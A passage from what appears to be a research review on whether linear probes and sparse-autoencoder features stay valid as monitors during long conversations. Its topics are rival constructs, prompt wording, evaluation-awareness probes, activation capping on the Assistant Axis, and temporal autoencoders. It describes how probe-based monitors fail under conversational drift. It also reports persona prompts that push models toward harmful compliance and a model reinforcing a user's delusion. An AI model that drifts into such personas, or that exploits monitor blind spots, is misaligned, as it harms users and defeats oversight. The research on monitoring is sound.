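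| Score | AUROC | Leakage | Conflict | Counterfactual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| T + 0.5N | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| T + 2N | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

All three scores look excellent on AUROC. The conflict result drops only when N outweighs T, and it would be perfect even for a score of −N, which contains no separate information about T. Counterfactual change recovers α, but it requires edits that change only N.

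#### Equally accurate probes with different sensitivities

Klein fitted 70 ordinary linear probes in each of four settings, on two models, using training data in which the target and the rival agreed nine times out of ten. The table gives the range of counterfactual change among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best:

| Target | Rival | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
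| Opinion of a restaurant's service | opinion of its food | 54–83% | 25–63% |
| Surgeon or nurse | gender | 9–42% | 11–33% |
| Negative product review | writing in the first person | 11–22% | 6–25% |
| Negative product review | words such as "not" | 3–12% | 2–11% |

On Qwen, changing the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name in a biography moved one probe's occupation score by 9% of the gap between surgeons and nurses, and another's by 42%, although the two probes identified the occupation equally well. Choosing the more accurate probe wouldn't reliably help, since the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings. Checking that a probe responds to its target wouldn't reliably help either, because all of the near-best restaurant probes responded strongly to edits about service, regardless of how they responded to edits about food.

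In the product-review experiment, the probes' sensitivity evidently came from correlations in their training data rather than from how people ordinarily write reviews. In the original data, reviewers used the first person about equally often in positive and negative reviews, but used words such as "not" about twice as often in negative ones. Yet when Klein selected training data in which both features had the same strong correlation with sentiment, the probes came to depend more on the first person.

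Training on data in which the target and the rival were uncorrelated mostly removed the effect. The average shift fell to no more than 8% of the gap in the biography and product-review settings. The restaurant probes still depended somewhat on food, and individual edits could still change a score substantially even where the average shift was small. On Qwen, the median absolute change was 25% of the gap, compared with 6% for placebo edits that only replaced neutral words with synonyms, although the placebo edits were also smaller.

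Geometry may explain part of what remained. Suppose the model represents the target along a direction u and the rival along v. With balanced data, subtracting the average activations gives w = u, and changing only the rival moves the score by u·v. This shift is zero only if u and v are perpendicular. In the restaurant reviews, the cosine between them was between 0.65 and 0.83. This overlap affected logistic regression much less than the difference of averages, the method Marks and Tegmark preferred for finding truth directions.

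A developer who has labels for the rival can do better without writing any edits. Klein selected probes by their conflict result on development data, and the candidates included probes with the rival's direction projected out. For occupation on Qwen, this reduced the counterfactual change from 22% to 3% and lowered AUROC by only 0.002. These results cover opinions and occupations in short texts, with edits screened by language models, and the numbers may not carry over to probes for truth.

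#### Rivals to truth

Von Klinski and colleagues' tests for likelihood, persona belief and compliance are conflict tests in Klein's sense, because the rival property opposes the truth in every example. The compliance test was the hardest. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39 on this test, so they tended to rank a wrong answer in the requested brackets above a right answer without them. The other probe reached 0.956 on compliance but 0.000 on persona belief.

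A probe can pass all three tests and still fail in another context. On Gemma 4 31B, one earlier probe passed them almost perfectly, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when the true and false answers both followed a persona's prompt. Some attribute outside the three tests must have affected its scores. A probe can also get a perfect conflict result while still depending on the rival to a smaller degree, as the score T + 0.5N illustrates.

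In a conversation about chakras, the most important alternative explanation is that the probe tracks what the current speaker would sincerely assert rather than what is true. Distinguishing the two would require many conversations in which speakers sincerely hold false views on different topics, with the answers labelled by whether they are factually true. Opposite-day examples and single-turn persona prompts do not provide such conversations.

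### Changing the wording of the fitting prompts

Many probes start from a contrast between two prompts, such as an instruction to be honest and one to be deceptive. A developer could word each prompt in many ways, and if the probe measures the intended construct, the wording should matter little.

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) tested this on probes for evaluation awareness, which are meant to detect whether a model represents its current task as a test. Noël wrote six prompts that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, then paired each evaluation prompt with each ordinary-use prompt around identical task text, giving 36 pairs. For each pair, the probe's direction was the average activation under the evaluation prompt minus the average under the ordinary-use prompt.

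Directions calculated from the same pair of prompts on different halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, an angle of less than two degrees. Directions from different pairs of prompts had an average cosine of 0.3749, or about 68 degrees. A developer who checked stability only by resampling the tasks would have concluded that the direction was almost perfectly stable and missed how much it varied with the choice of prompts.

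The wording also changed the answer to whether larger models are more aware of evaluation, a question researchers have used such probes to study. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, Noël found a correlation with size of +0.94 when contrasting one evaluation prompt with a prompt about an agent halfway through a live job, and −0.82 when contrasting the same prompt with a private chat. Of the 36 prompt pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Two published studies had reported correlations of opposite signs, and both results fall within the range Noël found.

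#### Why more prompts help and more items do not

Noël analysed the scores with generalizability theory, which Cronbach and other psychologists set out in 1972. Suppose several examiners mark the same students' essays on several topics. The marks vary because students differ, some examiners are stricter, some topics are harder, and examiners disagree about which students are better. Researchers can use the theory to estimate how much variance comes from each source, then calculate how reliable the ranking would be with more examiners or topics. An examiner who is equally strict with everyone doesn't affect the ranking, but disagreement about which students are better distorts it, and setting more essays for the same examiner won't average that out.

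In Noël's study the models take the place of the students, the prompt pairs are the examiners and the scored texts are the topics. The reliability of a ranking of models is

Eρ² = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₚ/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/kn)

where σ²ₘ is the variance between models, σ²ₘₚ the variance from prompt pairs ranking the models differently, σ²ₘᵢ the same for sets of items, and σ²ᵣ the remainder. k is the number of prompt pairs and n the number of item sets.

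Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. With one prompt pair, the reliability coefficient Eρ² was 0.018, where 1 is perfect reliability and 0.80 is a conventional target. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, because adding items doesn't reduce σ²ₘₚ/k, the variance from the interaction between model and prompt pair divided by the number of prompt pairs. This implies that σ²ₘₚ is about 46 times the variance between models. Unlimited prompt pairs, with the same items, would raise reliability to 0.541.

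*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) uses a similar decomposition for surveys of models' preferences. If a model's preference ordering depends mainly on the questionnaire, the result applies only to that model with that questionnaire.

Noël estimates that about nine prompt pairs would be enough to reach a reliability of 0.80 if models differ as much as the published scores suggest. If they differ as little as Noël measured in Qwen2.5, no number of pairs would be enough. These estimates come from only four models. Single-prompt reliability was low in each of three model series, but it ranged from 0.012 to 0.263, so the number of pairs needed will vary.

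#### From comparing models to monitoring answers

A monitor ranks answers, so its developer would compare answers instead of models, scoring the same answers with, say, ten probes fitted with different prompts. If the probes rank the answers differently, the developer can't attribute the ranking to factuality alone. If the probes agree on the ranking but some give higher scores overall than others, each probe needs its own threshold.

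No study has done this for factuality in a long conversation, but the wording of the instructions matters for deception probes. Natarajan and colleagues fitted 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens the probes read. The choice of honest and dishonest instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and no other factor explained more than 3%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the choice of instructions explained 71.0%.

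Averaging over prompts works only if they all measure the same construct, a condition that *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) states for prompt variants in general. If all ten prompts call for truthful answers, each probe may mix truth with the expected answer, and averaging the probes will then measure that mixture more reliably. A developer therefore has to deal with rival constructs, such as the expected answer, before averaging over wordings.

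Noël also found that word counts alone could separate the test texts with an AUROC of 0.993. Directions built from shuffled labels, which should contain no information about evaluation, reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores, partly because the usual score takes the best result over all layers and ignores its sign. Under those rules, 0.5 is too low a baseline, and a shuffled-label probe scored the same way is a fairer one.

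Sometimes a change of prompt does little harm. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted their truth probe on plain text and then applied it to held-out statements in a chat format. The probe separated true from false almost as well as one fitted in that format, which had an AUROC of about 0.98, but its scores had shifted. The change preserved metric invariance but not scalar invariance, so they reported differences between scores and did not interpret the absolute values.

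### Asking known-answer questions inside the conversation

A developer can test rivals and wordings before anyone uses the probe, but a real conversation may still differ from anything those tests covered. A more direct check is to put questions with known answers into the monitored conversation and see whether the probe still ranks the right answers higher.

Generic questions are the easiest to prepare, but a probe that ranks them correctly can still fail on specific topics. In the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, generic questions kept their ranking while questions about chakras reversed. Adding a few topical questions to a mostly generic set hardly helps if the developer looks only at the total. A probe that ranks 90 generic questions correctly and 10 questions about chakras backwards still scores 90% overall, so the developer has to report each topic separately.

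The number of topical questions matters too. If the probe would rank a share p of such questions wrongly, and its errors are independent, the chance of it ranking all n questions correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. A probe with an error rate of 14% or more would have less than a 5% chance of ranking twenty questions correctly. With sixty questions, the same is true for error rates of about 5% or more. The real assurance is weaker because errors are probably not independent, since a conversation that moves one claim about chakras probably moves related claims as well.

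Topical questions also need agreed answers. "Can an X-ray show a blocked chakra?" is a better test item than "Do you experience qualia?", whose answer people dispute. The set should include questions whose true answer is "Yes", such as "Does a person with bacterial meningitis still need antibiotics after a chakra healing?" Otherwise, a conversation that makes the model more agreeable could look like one that makes it less factual.

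It is hard to know where a topic ends. The chakras conversation also made Gemma less accurate about its own identity, and a developer who tested only claims about energy and the body would have missed this. The check assumes that unverified claims behave like related claims whose truth is settled. A persuasive conversation may shift vague or unfamiliar claims first, so results on textbook questions could still look good after those claims have shifted.

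#### When the question changes the reading

Asking a question can change a probe's reading, so Martorell and Bianchi asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation. This kept the question and its answer from affecting later turns or the other test questions, but the question could still affect the reading taken straight after it, where they found a large displacement of their mood probes.

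A developer could measure that displacement for factuality by scoring a claim twice, once where the model makes it and once at the answer to a question about it. The developer would need to fit and check the probe at both positions, because the same direction may not work at both. If the two readings rank a set of known claims in a similar order, the question probably does little harm.

The test question should be worded just as carefully. The added turn of evaluation and self-criticism partly restored Gemma's readings on chakras, so a question that is obviously a test could undo the reversal it was meant to detect.

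### Scoring the same claim in an empty context

For a claim nobody has verified, there is no known answer to compare with. A developer can still ask whether the conversation has changed the reading. Let

m(c) = φ(q, "Yes") − φ(q, "No")

be the difference between the scores of the two answers to question q in context c. The monitor computes it in the conversation and again in an empty context, and flags the claim if the signs differ. Using the difference removes any offset common to the two answers.

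This is a proposal. Lampinen and colleagues scored their questions in both contexts to study the reversals, but didn't test how many false claims such a monitor would catch. Gemma's answers give a rough idea of how many it would flag. Gemma answered 77.8% of the chakras questions correctly before the conversation and none afterwards, so comparing its answers would have flagged those and missed the other 22.2%, which were wrong both times. On general facts, where accuracy fell from 99.0% to 95.0%, the comparison would have flagged between 4% and 6%.

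Those figures come from the answers alone. Comparing answers is easier than probing and works on models whose activations are inaccessible, so a probe is useful only if it adds something, for instance by catching cases where the model gives the same answer in both contexts but represents it differently. Nobody has measured how often that happens in conversations of this kind.

The most similar method is one that Li and colleagues propose for measuring social concepts in text. They suggest rewriting a document to remove the concept of interest while keeping its topic and style, then subtracting the rewritten version's score from the original's. Their worked example doesn't test this step. Their subtraction is meant to leave the concept being measured. Subtracting the score from an empty context instead leaves the effect of the conversation, because the empty context keeps the claim and removes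 only the conversation, so the result can't serve as a corrected factuality score.

Whether that effect is a problem depends on the claim:

| Claim | Reading in an empty context | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| An X-ray can show a blocked chakra | usable, if the model knows the answer | the conversation may have reversed the reading |
| The user's meeting is on Thursday | a guess | the model has used what the user said |
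| A company's new chief executive took over last week | possibly outdated | the conversation may be right |
| The second option is cheaper | meaningless without the conversation | nothing |

The comparison works best for settled, self-contained facts that the model learned in training and that the conversation gives no good reason to doubt. A monitor could sample the ordinary assistant's answers several times, as von Klinski and colleagues do, to find claims on which the model has a stable starting position. Checking whether that position is right would still require knowing the truth.

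Agreement between the contexts is less informative than a difference, because a model that learned a medical myth in training may produce the same wrong probe reading before and after any conversation. Even in an empty context, the model is in the role of the assistant that developers trained it to be, so the comparison uses that assistant's view as its reference.

### A protocol for one conversation

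Suppose a company wants to use a factuality probe in a wellness chatbot, and has a transcript of a 30-turn conversation in which the model gradually comes to endorse chakra healing. The readings in this example are invented.

Before looking at the conversation, the company's researchers fit the probe with ten different prompt pairs and measure how much its output depends on the rival properties they can name. They fix the probe's direction, threshold and layer. They also prepare 60 generic questions and 60 about chakras and health. The questions have agreed answers, half "Yes" and half "No", and the researchers keep only those that the model reliably answers correctly in an empty context.

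They then score both answers to every question in an empty context, after turn 10 and after turn 30, each time in a separate copy of the conversation. Finally, they fit a new probe at each point, using 40 of the chakras questions, and test it on the other 20.

| Reading | Empty context | Turn 10 | Turn 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic questions, average for factual answers | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Generic questions, average for non-factual answers | −3.0 | −3.1 | −2.9 |
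| Chakras questions, average for factual answers | 2.5 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| Chakras questions, average for non-factual answers | −2.5 | −3.5 | 1.5 |
| AUROC of the refitted probe on chakras questions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Refitting the probe tests configural invariance. The refitted probe still works, so the activations still separate true from false answers about chakras. But the new direction may not measure truth. By turn 30 the true answers are also the ones the speaker rejects, so fitting a probe only on questions about chakras can't show which of the two it detects.

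The fixed probe tests metric invariance. At turn 10 it still scores factual answers about chakras 3.0 higher on average than nonfactual ones, down from 5.0. At turn 30 the difference is −3.5, so the ranking has reversed. The researchers should also count how many individual questions the probe ranks correctly, because the average can stay positive even if the ranking reversed early for a minority of questions.

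Scalar invariance fails sooner: at turn 10 both averages for chakras are below zero, so a monitor with its threshold at zero labels most true answers "non-factual". Adding 2 to every score would correct the averages at that turn without making the generic ones wrong, but it would not correct the reversed ranking at turn 30. Lin requires at least scalar invariance before researchers compare the average scores of people and language models, and a monitor that applies one threshold everywhere needs it for the same reason. The probe would have passed all these tests on the generic questions.

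Then a user asks whether a healer can dissolve a kidney stone by realigning a chakra, which isn't among the prepared questions. The difference between "Yes" and "No" is −4 in an empty context and +3 at turn 30. The conversation contains assertions about healing but no evidence about kidney stones, so the monitor should send the exchange to a reviewer, even though the probe's output at turn 30 is "factual".

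#### What the probe's report should state

Lin recommends limiting claims to the models, prompts and dates that researchers have tested. Li and colleagues propose a "Validity Card" that lists the evidence for a measure, and their example illustrates why accuracy and stability aren't enough. They scored online comments for gratitude with eight variants of a measure. The variants agreed well with one another and with human labels, yet a comment's topic alone could predict 78% of the variance in the score they checked for topic effects. Among 17 influential papers on measuring social concepts, they found none that had fully ruled out irrelevant influences like this.

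A scope statement for the invented probe could read as follows:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Instrument | One named model version, chat format, layer and token position, with the direction and threshold fixed before testing |
| Intended reading | Ranks true answers above false ones on settled factual questions |
| Rivals tested | Requested answer, likelihood and persona belief, with the counterfactual change for each |
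| Rival not excluded | What the current speaker would sincerely assert |
| Fitting prompts | Ten pairs, with the result for every pair and for shuffled labels |
| Contexts tested | An empty context and one conversation about chakras, at turns 10 and 30 |
| Generic questions | Ranking and threshold held at both turns |
| Chakras questions | Threshold failed by turn 10 and ranking by turn 30 |
| Not tested | Other conversations, disputed questions, and claims that depend on what the user has said |
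| Use | An alarm for review on generic facts; no "factual" reading on chakras or health once the conversation has turned to them |
| Retest | After any change to the model, the chat format or the probe |

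## Stabilising or tracking the model's representations

A scope statement records where a probe fails but doesn't fix the probe. A developer might try to stop the model's activations from moving during a conversation, so that a probe fitted beforehand still applies. Or the developer could let the activations move and read them with a tool designed to account for the movement. Researchers have built working versions of both, but not to stabilise factuality probes.

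### Holding the model in its usual role

If a conversation reverses a probe by changing the role the model plays, holding the role steady might prevent the reversal. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B for a direction that represents the model's role.

They compiled 275 roles, including "consultant", "reviewer", "ghost" and "leviathan". For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 responses. A judge model removed the responses that didn't express the role, and they averaged the activations over the tokens of the remaining responses to get a vector for the role. They also recorded each model answering in its default persona, which they call the Assistant.

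The team then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The leading direction ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer, with the Assistant near the reviewer end. The roles' positions along this direction were similar in all three models, with pairwise correlations above 0.92. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis more simply, as the average Assistant activation minus the average vector of the roles the model fully adopted. At the middle layer, the axis's cosine similarity with the leading direction was above 0.71 in every model.

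Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to take on other identities, and strong steering made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, poetic style. The chakras conversation plausibly lies far from the Assistant end, but Lampinen and colleagues did not measure its position.

#### Which conversations drift

To see how models move along the axis, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

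Coding may be less safe than this suggests. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of long sessions in which models work as coding agents, tested 23 models from 10 organisations and found substantial drift in some of them. It also reports that compacting the context did not reliably remove the drift, but a single "anchor" to the assistant role largely restored the intended manner.

Lu and colleagues could predict a response's position on the axis fairly well from the user's latest message alone (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but they could barely predict how far the response had moved from the previous one (R² of 0.10). The position therefore seems to depend more on the latest message than on the previous position. Gemma's factuality readings swung in a similar way when it argued both sides, but they recovered only partly after the turn of self-criticism, so earlier text may have a more lasting effect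 on them than on position along the axis.

#### Activation capping

To keep a model near the Assistant end, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which changes an activation only when it falls below a set position on the axis. Let a be the axis scaled to length 1, so that a·h is the position of activation h, and let τ be the lowest position allowed. Capping replaces h with

h − a · min(a·h − τ, 0)

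If a·h is above τ, the minimum is 0 and the activation doesn't change. If a·h is 2 and τ is 5, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3a to the activation, which raises a·h to 5. The activation's components perpendicular to a stay the same.

The team set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in their collection of role-play and Assistant responses. They applied the cap at every token in layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. This value was close to the average position of the Assistant's own responses, so the cap probably adjusts many ordinary responses as well as drifted ones.

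They tested capping on 1,100 prompts that told the model to adopt a persona likely to comply with a harmful request. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced the rate by nearly 60% according to the paper, or by roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. It did not reduce overall performance on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The team chose the layers and the cap by comparing these same scores, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

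Lu and colleagues also replayed the user's messages from conversations that had gone badly. In one, a user came to believe they were uncovering a new theory of machine sentience, and Qwen encouraged them even after they mentioned that their family was worried. With capping, Qwen answered more cautiously and did not reinforce the delusion.

#### Would a steady role keep the readings steady?

The main experiments on capping measured the models' responses and their positions on the axis. None applied a factuality probe, so they don't show whether capping prevents a conversation from reversing one. However, we can work out from the formula for capping how it would affect a probe at the same layer.

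Let v again be the activation for the factual answer minus the activation for the non-factual one. If both answers fall below τ, capping moves them to the same position on the axis, which removes the part of v that lay along a. The difference between their scores becomes

w·v − (a·v)(w·a)

If the probe's direction w is perpendicular to the axis, w·a is 0 and capping has no effect on the ranking. Otherwise, capping could help or do harm. In the invented example of the sailor who insists that whales are fish, w is (2, −1), v is (−2, −1) and the difference in scores is −3. If the Assistant Axis were (1, 0), capping would raise the difference to 1 and correct the ranking. If the axis were (0, 1), capping would lower the difference to −4. But capping along (1, 0) would also reduce the difference between the scores of the answers about sound from 5 to 1 if those answers also fell below τ.

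Capping can also affect a probe at a later layer, but not one at an earlier layer, because an activation depends only on lower layers at the same token and the tokens before it. In Gemma 3 27B, the reversals appeared at around layers 24 to 26 of 62. If a developer capped that model at a depth similar to the one used in Qwen, about 70% of the way through, a probe at layer 30 would give the same readings on a replayed conversation with or without capping.

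The outcome could be different if the model wrote its own replies. A capped model might decline to endorse chakra healing, so the context would contain fewer of the assertions that may have caused the reversal. This seems the most promising way for capping to help a factuality probe, but it would not help if the user's arguments alone could shift the readings.

There is also evidence that a model can change roles without much change in its factuality readings. Sturgeon and colleagues found this when they had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures, and Lu and colleagues' tests of capping included the same model. Besides, the axis measures how far a model is from its usual role, not which opinions the new role involves. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, yet "demon" led to more harmful responses. Two characters who argue for and against machine consciousness could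 likewise have the same position on the axis but opposite factuality readings.

A direct test would replay the chakras conversation with and without capping and apply the same frozen probe both times. The cap would have to start below the layer where factuality becomes decodable. If capping returned the readings to normal, this would be evidence that the model's role caused the reversal. If the readings stayed reversed even though the activations were back in the Assistant's usual range, the cause would more likely be the text itself or some aspect of the role that the axis doesn't capture.

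#### What a steadier model could lose

Lampinen and colleagues call adaptation to context a "double-edged sword" because it can lead a model astray but also lets it use new information. Suppressing all adaptation would therefore suppress the useful kind too.

Capping is much narrower than that. In ordinary chats, all the directions in which Lu and colleagues' role vectors varied accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations, and capping limits only one direction, the Assistant Axis. It should therefore leave most of the model's adaptation intact. But a conversation could still change the factuality readings by moving activations along other directions.

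Capping could have side effects that the four benchmarks don't measure. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that internal features that move a model between acting as the Assistant and telling a story also move it between the Assistant and role-play. So capping might make a model worse at writing fiction. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found significant side effects in 33% to 50% of the pairs of behaviours it tested, many of them part of a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers. Those results come from ordinary steering, and capping is meant to intervene less, but they suggest that four benchmarks are too few to rule out side effects. Capping also changes the activations that the factuality probe reads, so a developer would need to refit or recheck the probe with capping switched on.

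### Why sparse autoencoders assume a fixed meaning

Researchers can try to separate the parts of activations that change from the parts that stay the same, instead of restricting how activations move. Many already use sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers typically name a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly.

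For the token at position t, the autoencoder approximates the activation hₜ as Dzₜ. The columns of D are the features' directions, and zₜ lists how active each feature is, with most entries equal to zero. Training looks for the dictionary and the feature activations that minimise

(1/T) Σ [ |hₜ − Dzₜ|² + βR(zₜ) ]

where T is the number of tokens. The first term is the reconstruction error. R is a penalty that keeps the number of active features small, and β sets its weight.

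A sparse autoencoder encodes each token separately, using the same dictionary at every position. A researcher who names a feature "false claim" after looking at short passages will therefore use the same name at turn fifty of a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues point out that common interpretations of sparse autoencoders assume a feature's meaning stays the same throughout a text. If the meaning changes with context, the feature's name can become inaccurate, just as a frozen probe can.

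Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, identify a related statistical assumption in the training objective. Minimising error plus a penalty is equivalent to finding the most probable feature activations under a prior, which here means a distribution assumed before seeing the data. Because the penalties for separate tokens are added together, the corresponding probabilities are multiplied:

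P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp[−βR(z₁)] × … × exp[−βR(z_T)]

This prior treats the features at each token as independent of those at every other token. It is also stationary (the same at every position), which implies that the model needs about as many features at token 5,000 as at token 5.

The activations of the two pretrained models that Lubana and colleagues examined do not behave this way. The number of dimensions needed to describe them rose steadily with position in the text, but stayed nearly constant for artificial stationary data. The correlation between activations a fixed distance apart also depended on their position in the text. The activations of the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation.

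These results show that activation statistics change over a text, but they don't show that any feature changes its meaning. A feature for chakras could become active more often as a conversation continues and still mean the same thing. A method could also model the changing statistics well and still contain a "factuality" feature whose meaning reverses.

### Separating the predictable from the new

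Lubana and colleagues propose a method called Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a part that the context predicts and a part that is new. It compares the current activation with the earlier ones, gives more weight to the most relevant, and combines them into a predictable code pₜ. It then subtracts Dpₜ from the activation and encodes the remainder as a new code nₜ, much as an ordinary sparse autoencoder would. Training minimises

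(1/T) Σ [ |hₜ − D(pₜ + nₜ)|² + βR(nₜ) ]

The penalty applies only to the new code, so the predictable code can use any number of features. The method assumes independence between tokens only for the new code.

The team trained it on Gemma 2 2B's activations for a billion tokens. To check what each part captured, they divided the activations into slowly and quickly changing components and measured how similar each code was to each component, on a scale from 0 to 1.

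| Code | Similarity to slow component | Similarity to fast component |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoders | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

So the method separated slow information from fast. Lubana and colleagues then applied it to the first 350 tokens of 1,000 chats, using instruction-tuned Gemma. In a two-dimensional plot, only the predictable code cleanly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's. It also followed a much straighter path through a conversation, scoring about 2 on a measure of how winding the path was, compared with 25 to 30 for the other codes.

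The main experiments don't include a truth probe or a conversation that reverses one. But the chat result shows that the smoothest part of the representation can track who is speaking, and a factuality probe needs to be insensitive to that.

The method also can't repair a reversed ranking just by removing the predictable part. Both answers to a question follow the same text, so if the predictable code depended only on that text, it would be identical for "Yes" and "No" and would cancel when one score was subtracted from the other. The reversal would then lie entirely in the new code. In practice the cancellation isn't exact, because the method also uses the current activation to decide which earlier tokens are relevant. A developer would still have to test whether a probe fitted on the new code keeps its ranking, since the objective doesn't ensure that it will.

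### Making some features last

Two other methods keep the sparse features but encourage some of them to persist from one token to the next.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve 20% of the features for high-level content and 80% for details. They add a training term that rewards high-level features for being similar at adjacent tokens of the same text and different across texts. Without the reward for differing across texts, the features could score well on the term by never changing. The method explicitly assumes that high-level content stays constant over a text.

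They measured smoothness by the largest jump in a feature's activation between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the model's activation, so lower values are smoother. On Gemma 2 2B, the high-level features averaged 0.10, compared with 0.15 for the corresponding features of a similar autoencoder without the extra term. Both autoencoders explained 75% of the variance in activations. Probes using the temporal features were also better at identifying a text's subject. When they joined four unrelated passages, the most active features mostly changed at the boundaries, but some stayed active in later passages whose subject they no longer fitted.

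Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training determine how long each feature lasts. Each feature has a stored value m, which is a running average of its activations z:

mₜ = r mₜ₋₁ + (1 − r)zₜ

Training sets a separate r for each feature, between 0 and 0.999, according to how much the feature's past values help reconstruct later activations. If a feature stops being active, its stored value halves in about 7 tokens when r is 0.9, 69 tokens at 0.99 and 690 tokens at 0.999. In a conversation as long as the one between Shanahan and Claude, even the slowest-decaying feature would retain almost nothing from the opening unless later text activated it again.

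On Gemma 2 2B, the slowest 1% of features had a smoothness of 0.03 (lower is smoother), compared with 0.10 for the high-level features of a Temporal Sparse Autoencoder. This comparison is biased towards the new method, because a running average changes slowly whatever it is averaging. A more convincing result is that the slowest features, selected without labels, predicted the current subject in a series of exam questions nearly as well as features selected using the subject labels. But the slow features were harder to describe, with automatically written explanations scoring 0.79 for them and 0.89 for the fast ones.

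Luo and colleagues also tested the method on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. They fitted a linear probe at the end of the suspicious text and applied it unchanged up to 350 tokens later. The probe's accuracy fell towards chance with ordinary sparse features but stayed higher with the slow features.

This tests a frozen probe in a changing context, but the features only need to preserve evidence of something that has already happened. Slow features are poorly suited to a factuality probe, which has to classify a new answer. When two answers follow the same text, the earlier stored values cancel, so their stored values differ by (1 − r)(z⁺ − z⁻), where z⁺ and z⁻ are the feature's activations for the factual and non-factual answers. When r is 0.99, only 1% of the difference between the two activations reaches the stored value at the answer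 token.

None of these methods' main experiments used a conversation known to reverse a factuality probe. The closest tests were these:

| Method | What it does | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Activation capping | keeps activations above a limit on the Assistant Axis | replayed conversations about AI consciousness and emotional distress, without a factuality probe |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | separates predictable from new information | the first 350 tokens of ordinary chats |
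| Temporal Sparse Autoencoders | make a preset group of features similar at adjacent tokens | passages on unrelated subjects joined together |
| Persistent Sparse Autoencoders | learn how long each feature should last | a frozen prompt-injection probe, up to 350 tokens later |

### What a smooth feature tracks

A feature can be smooth over time because it tracks the truth, the topic or the speaker's role. In the chakras conversation, the facts never change, the topic stays much the same and the role lasts for many turns. Rewarding smoothness in training therefore does not favour a feature that tracks one of these over another. The problem resembles aliasing in a probe's fitting data.

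The argument between two copies of a model would help to separate features for role, topic and truth. The role changes with each speaker while the facts and the topic stay the same, so a feature that tracks the role should change with each speaker too. A topic feature should stay steady, but it couldn't be used to tell which answer is right. A truth feature would have to rank the correct answer higher whichever side the model was arguing. It would also have to do this at the end of the chakras conversation, in which the speaker's position hardly varies and the false claims accumulate.

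Researchers could run this test on recorded activations. They would use questions asked in an empty context and on opposite day to fit separate probes on the predictable code, the new code and each group of slow or fast features. They would then freeze the probes and apply them throughout both conversations. If one of these probes kept the correct ranking while a probe on the full activation reversed it, that would be the first direct evidence that tracking change over time can preserve a factuality reading.

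Even if all the probes reversed, a developer could still use the slow features as a warning that a conversation has moved away from the contexts in which they tested the factuality probe. Lu and colleagues similarly suggest using the Assistant Axis as a live measure of a model's drift from its intended identity. A monitor could then withhold its "factual" label whenever the drift became large. But it would withhold the label unnecessarily during harmless fiction, and it would miss any conversation that changed the factuality readings while the model still sounded as it usually does.
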